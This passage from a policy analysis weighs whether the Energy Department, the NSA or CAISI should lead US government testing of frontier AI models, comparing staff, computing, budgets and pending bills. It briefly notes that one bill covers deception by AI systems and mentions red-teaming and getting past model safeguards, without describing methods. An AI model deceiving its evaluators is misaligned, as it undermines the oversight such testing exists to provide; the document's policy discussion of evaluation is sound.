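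NNSA has red-teamed Claude for nuclear risk, and CAISI has tested unreleased models for hacking and other dangers. VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models is therefore too strong, though it is more plausible for attacks that depend on secret methods. Even on encryption, NIST has expertise, since it writes the government's civilian encryption standards.

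Secure buildings also exist outside the Energy Department and the NSA. CAISI's agreements with companies already allow classified testing. Research centers that work under contract for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, have secure facilities and technical staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed using such centers as outside assessors for the NSA's program. British intelligence officials got access to Mythos through UK AISI, so a spy agency can get access to a model through a civilian institute.

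Some lawmakers wanted to make this kind of sharing routine. The TEST AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2023, would have had NIST develop testbeds for AI systems with the Energy Department. NIST would have contributed its experience with measurement. The department would have contributed its laboratories and computers, on the assumption that NIST could use the machines without owning them.

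CAISI can ask NNSA to lend it a weapons expert or time on a classified testbed, but it can't order the agency to provide either, and NNSA may put a weapons deadline first. CAISI also can't publish a secret finding or share it with its own uncleared staff. The larger agencies have control over these resources and the secret knowledge itself, neither of which CAISI can easily get.

The table separates what each agency has from what public evidence shows it can use to test frontier models.

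| Agency | What it has | Shown to be available for testing | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: staff | About 60,000 people at NNSA sites | NNSA specialists who red-teamed Claude from April 2024 | Number of testers; whether work on Claude continues |
| Energy: supercomputers | El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Venado, among others | No reserved time shown | How much time testers could get |
| Energy: AI testbeds | Systems at seven laboratories, some for classified data | Yes, including for other agencies | Current use by CAISI |
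| Energy: money | $25.4 billion for NNSA in FY2026 (appropriated); $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and Genesis in FY2027 (requested) | No separate amount shown | Spending on evaluations |
| NSA: staff and access | Hacking and codebreaking experts; Mythos and other models | Yes, including some unreleased models | Number of testers; which companies take part |
| NSA: computing | Classified cloud networks; a share of $9 billion for all spy agencies (requested) | Some, limited by a chip shortage in May 2026 | The NSA's share; how much would go to testing |
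| CISA | Knowledge of attacks on civilian systems; about a third fewer staff after 2025 | Shares the classified benchmarking task | Staff assigned to it |
| CAISI | About 30 staff; up to $10 million in FY2026 (a ceiling set by Congress) | Yes, including some classified testing with partners | How much classified testing it has done |

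## Does the capacity gap show who should lead?

Each contender has something the others lack, and its supporters conclude from this that it should lead. But an agency can run a testing program with borrowed experts and computers, as CAISI already does in part. Supporters of Energy or the NSA also have to show why borrowing isn't enough.

### The argument for the Energy Department

Tests for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a nuclear weapon, need secret knowledge and large computers. The Energy Department should lead because it has both and CAISI has neither. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to Energy, Defense or State, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article that cites two unnamed sources. The article mentions Energy's national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with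 AI companies. It also gives a reason unrelated to capacity, which is that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with CAISI's focus on safety.

The most detailed plan for putting the Department of Energy in charge is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have to join a testing program at the department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but the models would not have to pass the tests. A developer that refused to comply could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

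The sponsors of S. 2938 don't cite the Energy Department's capacity as a reason to choose it. In the statements published in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, both men emphasized public oversight, and Blumenthal called for "a federal entity" to scrutinize the models but didn't explain why it should be Energy. The bill contains no finding about the department's laboratories or computers and authorizes no money. It also requires the Energy Secretary to advise Congress within 360 days on changes that a permanent system might need, such as a new agency. The bill is mainly a case for mandatory testing, and Congress could give CAISI the same powers.

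Nuclear secrets also matter for only some of the tests. The bill covers deception by AI systems, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties and labor markets, and weapons designers have no special knowledge of most of these. Even research on whether attackers can extract dangerous biological information from a model can often proceed without classified material, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). For the tests that need weapons expertise, the Institute for Progress (IFP) expects CAISI to work with Energy or Homeland Security.

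The Energy Department's computers would matter more if S. 2938 became law. The department could then demand a model's weights and would need secure machines to run the model on, instead of using it in the company's data center.

### The argument for the NSA

Supporters of the NSA argue that the agency that knows most about the most urgent risk should lead. The risk of hacking made the dispute urgent in 2026, and the NSA has the government's best hackers. Some administration officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, according to Gold's August 2026 CNN story, *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

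Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accepts much of this but doesn't reach the same conclusion. In May he said that the government's "real computational brains" are at the NSA and that it would be "insane" to deny the agency the most capable hacking tools, Defense One reported. But he was arguing for the NSA to have access to those tools, and he wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too.

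Other people told CNN that CAISI was the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. Suppose the NSA gets past a model's safeguards with a classified technique. The company needs to know how the attack worked to fix the flaw, but the NSA can explain it only to employees with security clearances. Most employees of AI developers are foreign nationals, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. Foreign nationals generally can't get clearances. Still, secrecy doesn't make the work impossible, since NNSA and Anthropic turned classified nuclear tests into a safeguard that uncleared staff could use.

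Secrecy also makes computing power scarce. In 2025 US Central Command, which oversees military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips for classified work. Mahmood reports that its chief data officer knew of no one else in the Defense Department with that much AI computing power on classified networks. That year, cloud companies were building data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. The officer may not have known what the NSA had, but the example is consistent with the chip shortage that spy agencies reported in 2026.

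### The argument for CAISI

CAISI's supporters argue that testing depends mainly on specialists and on companies' willingness to share their models. CAISI has specialists and agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it would be cheap to enlarge, so its supporters conclude that Congress should expand it rather than build a rival elsewhere. Mahmood calls CAISI "the government's densest concentration of AI talent" and recommends an annual budget of $50 million to $100 million.

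Gold found that much of the industry also prefers CAISI, though companies may like a tester that can't force them to do anything. A staff of 30 can do only so much, however talented it is, so the argument for CAISI depends heavily on how easily it could grow.

In May 2026, IFP estimated the cost of everything the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan asks of CAISI. It consulted people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its figures with UK AISI's staffing. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" CAISI, able to do everything the plan asks, would cost $84 million, about a third of 1 percent of what NNSA received in FY2026.

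IFP supports a larger CAISI, so its assumptions are worth checking. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a $195,200 salary, benefits and other running costs. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for about 28 people and nothing else. At the lower salaries NIST plans for most of its new technical staff, with the same allowance for other costs, it would pay for 33 to 39 people. Either way, the current budget barely covers the current staff.

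IFP's method also gives a rough staff size for each version of CAISI. It adds 10 percent to staff costs for overhead, then 10 percent of that sum for contracts and 8 percent for computing. Working backward gives about 57 people for the limited CAISI and about 185 for the equipped one. The first figure is close to the 64 people CAISI would have if Congress approved the president's $27 million request, which suggests the lower estimate is realistic.

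### Are people scarcer than machines?

Computing would cost the equipped CAISI about $5.7 million a year, a small part of its budget. FAS likewise expects evaluations to require "millions of dollars a year in compute", because testers use models companies have already trained. If these figures are right, CAISI needs staff more than it needs the Energy Department's supercomputers.

The people CAISI needs are hard to hire. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to FAS. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, Mahmood notes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI needed to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources,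 OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Enlarging CAISI may therefore take time, even if it costs little.

The 8 percent figure for computing could also be too low. Mahmood describes CAISI's computing as costly and says this is why the center has so few people for its budget. If agencies started testing AI agents on tasks ten times as long, and costs rose in proportion, the equipped CAISI would spend $57 million a year on computing, almost as much as on staff. Cheaper computing would offset some of that increase. CAISI would also need more machines if it had to host many models itself, especially on classified networks. In that case, the Energy Department's resources would become a much stronger argument for putting that department in charge.

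### The British comparison

UK AISI, which has more than three times CAISI's staff, shows what a larger civilian institute can do. Two accounts imply that its budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, although they use different figures for CAISI. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, counting only CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Transformer gave UK AISI "almost six times" CAISI's funding, using a CAISI figure of $15 million that includes half of the two-year technology loan.

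That is close to IFP's estimate for an equipped CAISI, but UK AISI seems to spend the money differently. If it has about 100 people, it spends at least $800,000 per employee, compared with $330,000 to $500,000 at CAISI. Salaries probably don't explain the whole gap. UK AISI probably spends much more on computing, grants and outside research, which is another reason to suspect IFP's 8 percent is too low.

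UK AISI also has more published results. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and its publicly available counterpart, Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This fits the view that more money and staff produce better tests, but doesn't prove it. CAISI may have given its findings to the companies privately, and the White House had told it in June to stop publishing its own reports.

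### What Congress has done

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032. The sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

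The $20 million is weak evidence of what lawmakers think CAISI needs, because a House procedural rule kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, according to Transformer. Transformer also reported that the rule stopped members from formally proposing larger amounts, but the House Science Committee's own list shows that Obernolte offered the $100 million amendment before withdrawing it. The committee also gave CAISI more work by requiring it to track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own.

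The bill would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 experts at salaries above the normal limits. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person cap but withdrew the amendment. The Secretary could also study whether to move CAISI out of NIST. The June 16 draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) does not require this study and limits it to two destinations, another agency within Commerce or a new Commerce agency of its own. A move to Energy or Defense has come up only in lawmakers' discussions.

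The $100 million figure also appears in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, which would authorize $300 million for CAISI over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Another section would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, where it would license the private auditors who check AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Most Democrats found that provision too broad, so the draft's sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. One part, a House bill introduced in July, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

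H.R. 9363 had not reached a floor vote by late August (PRIA bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act*). A Senate bill, S. 3952, would also write CAISI into law at NIST and create AI testbeds for agencies to share (Congress.wiki, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), but Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon (St. George, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that also includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

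The table compares the annual budgets in this debate, in millions of dollars.

| Budget | Amount | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| CAISI, FY2026 | up to 10 | Appropriated |
| CAISI, FY2026, with half of the loan | about 15 | Appropriation plus loan |
| H.R. 9363 | 20 | Authorization approved by a House committee |
| Limited CAISI | 26 | IFP estimate |
| CAISI, FY2027 | 27 | Requested by the president |
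| UK AISI | about 80–90 | Calculated from press comparisons |
| Equipped CAISI | 84 | IFP estimate |
| Great American AI Act | 100 | Authorization proposed in a draft |

### Authority and independence

Transformer argues that more money alone would not give CAISI influence. Tests matter only if someone acts on the results, and neither the companies nor other agencies are legally required to listen to CAISI. In 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable temporarily. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have mattered less than a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

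This is only one case, and UK AISI complicates the argument. It has no regulatory powers either, yet it appears to have more influence on its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency. Expertise and connections can apparently make up for some of the missing legal power.

H.R. 9363 would connect CAISI more closely to the White House without making it a regulator. CAISI's director would join interagency discussions of AI policy at the White House and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Companies' participation would remain voluntary, and no government could use the information they gave CAISI to regulate them. That might encourage companies to be open, but it could also stop officials from using evidence of danger as grounds for regulation.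 A draft by Senate negotiators would go much further and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

CAISI's independence became a concern in fall 2026, when its staff began reporting informally to the White House. Critics told the AP that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Reuters reported that a White House official wanted CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Others hope the change will give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Their hope has some basis. Kratsios, one of the two officials meant to oversee CAISI's leaders, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", though Congress has the final say over the budget.

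### A new national AI laboratory

The FAS proposal would keep the work in the Commerce Department but move much of it outside the civil service. Commerce would sponsor a National AI Laboratory, a research center that the government funds and a contractor runs, as the California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The laboratory could pay more and hire faster than the government. CAISI would oversee it and coordinate standards.

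A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, FAS gives the Software Engineering Institute as a comparison, with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person. That is little more than half of IFP's figure for one technical employee at CAISI, so a laboratory meant to outbid the government for AI researchers could employ far fewer than 700 of them on that budget.

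Similar centers have recently taken about 18 months to set up, so the laboratory would do little to relieve CAISI's shortage of staff in FY2027. It would also need regular funding from Congress, and better pay would not give its researchers the power to make companies or officials act on their findings.
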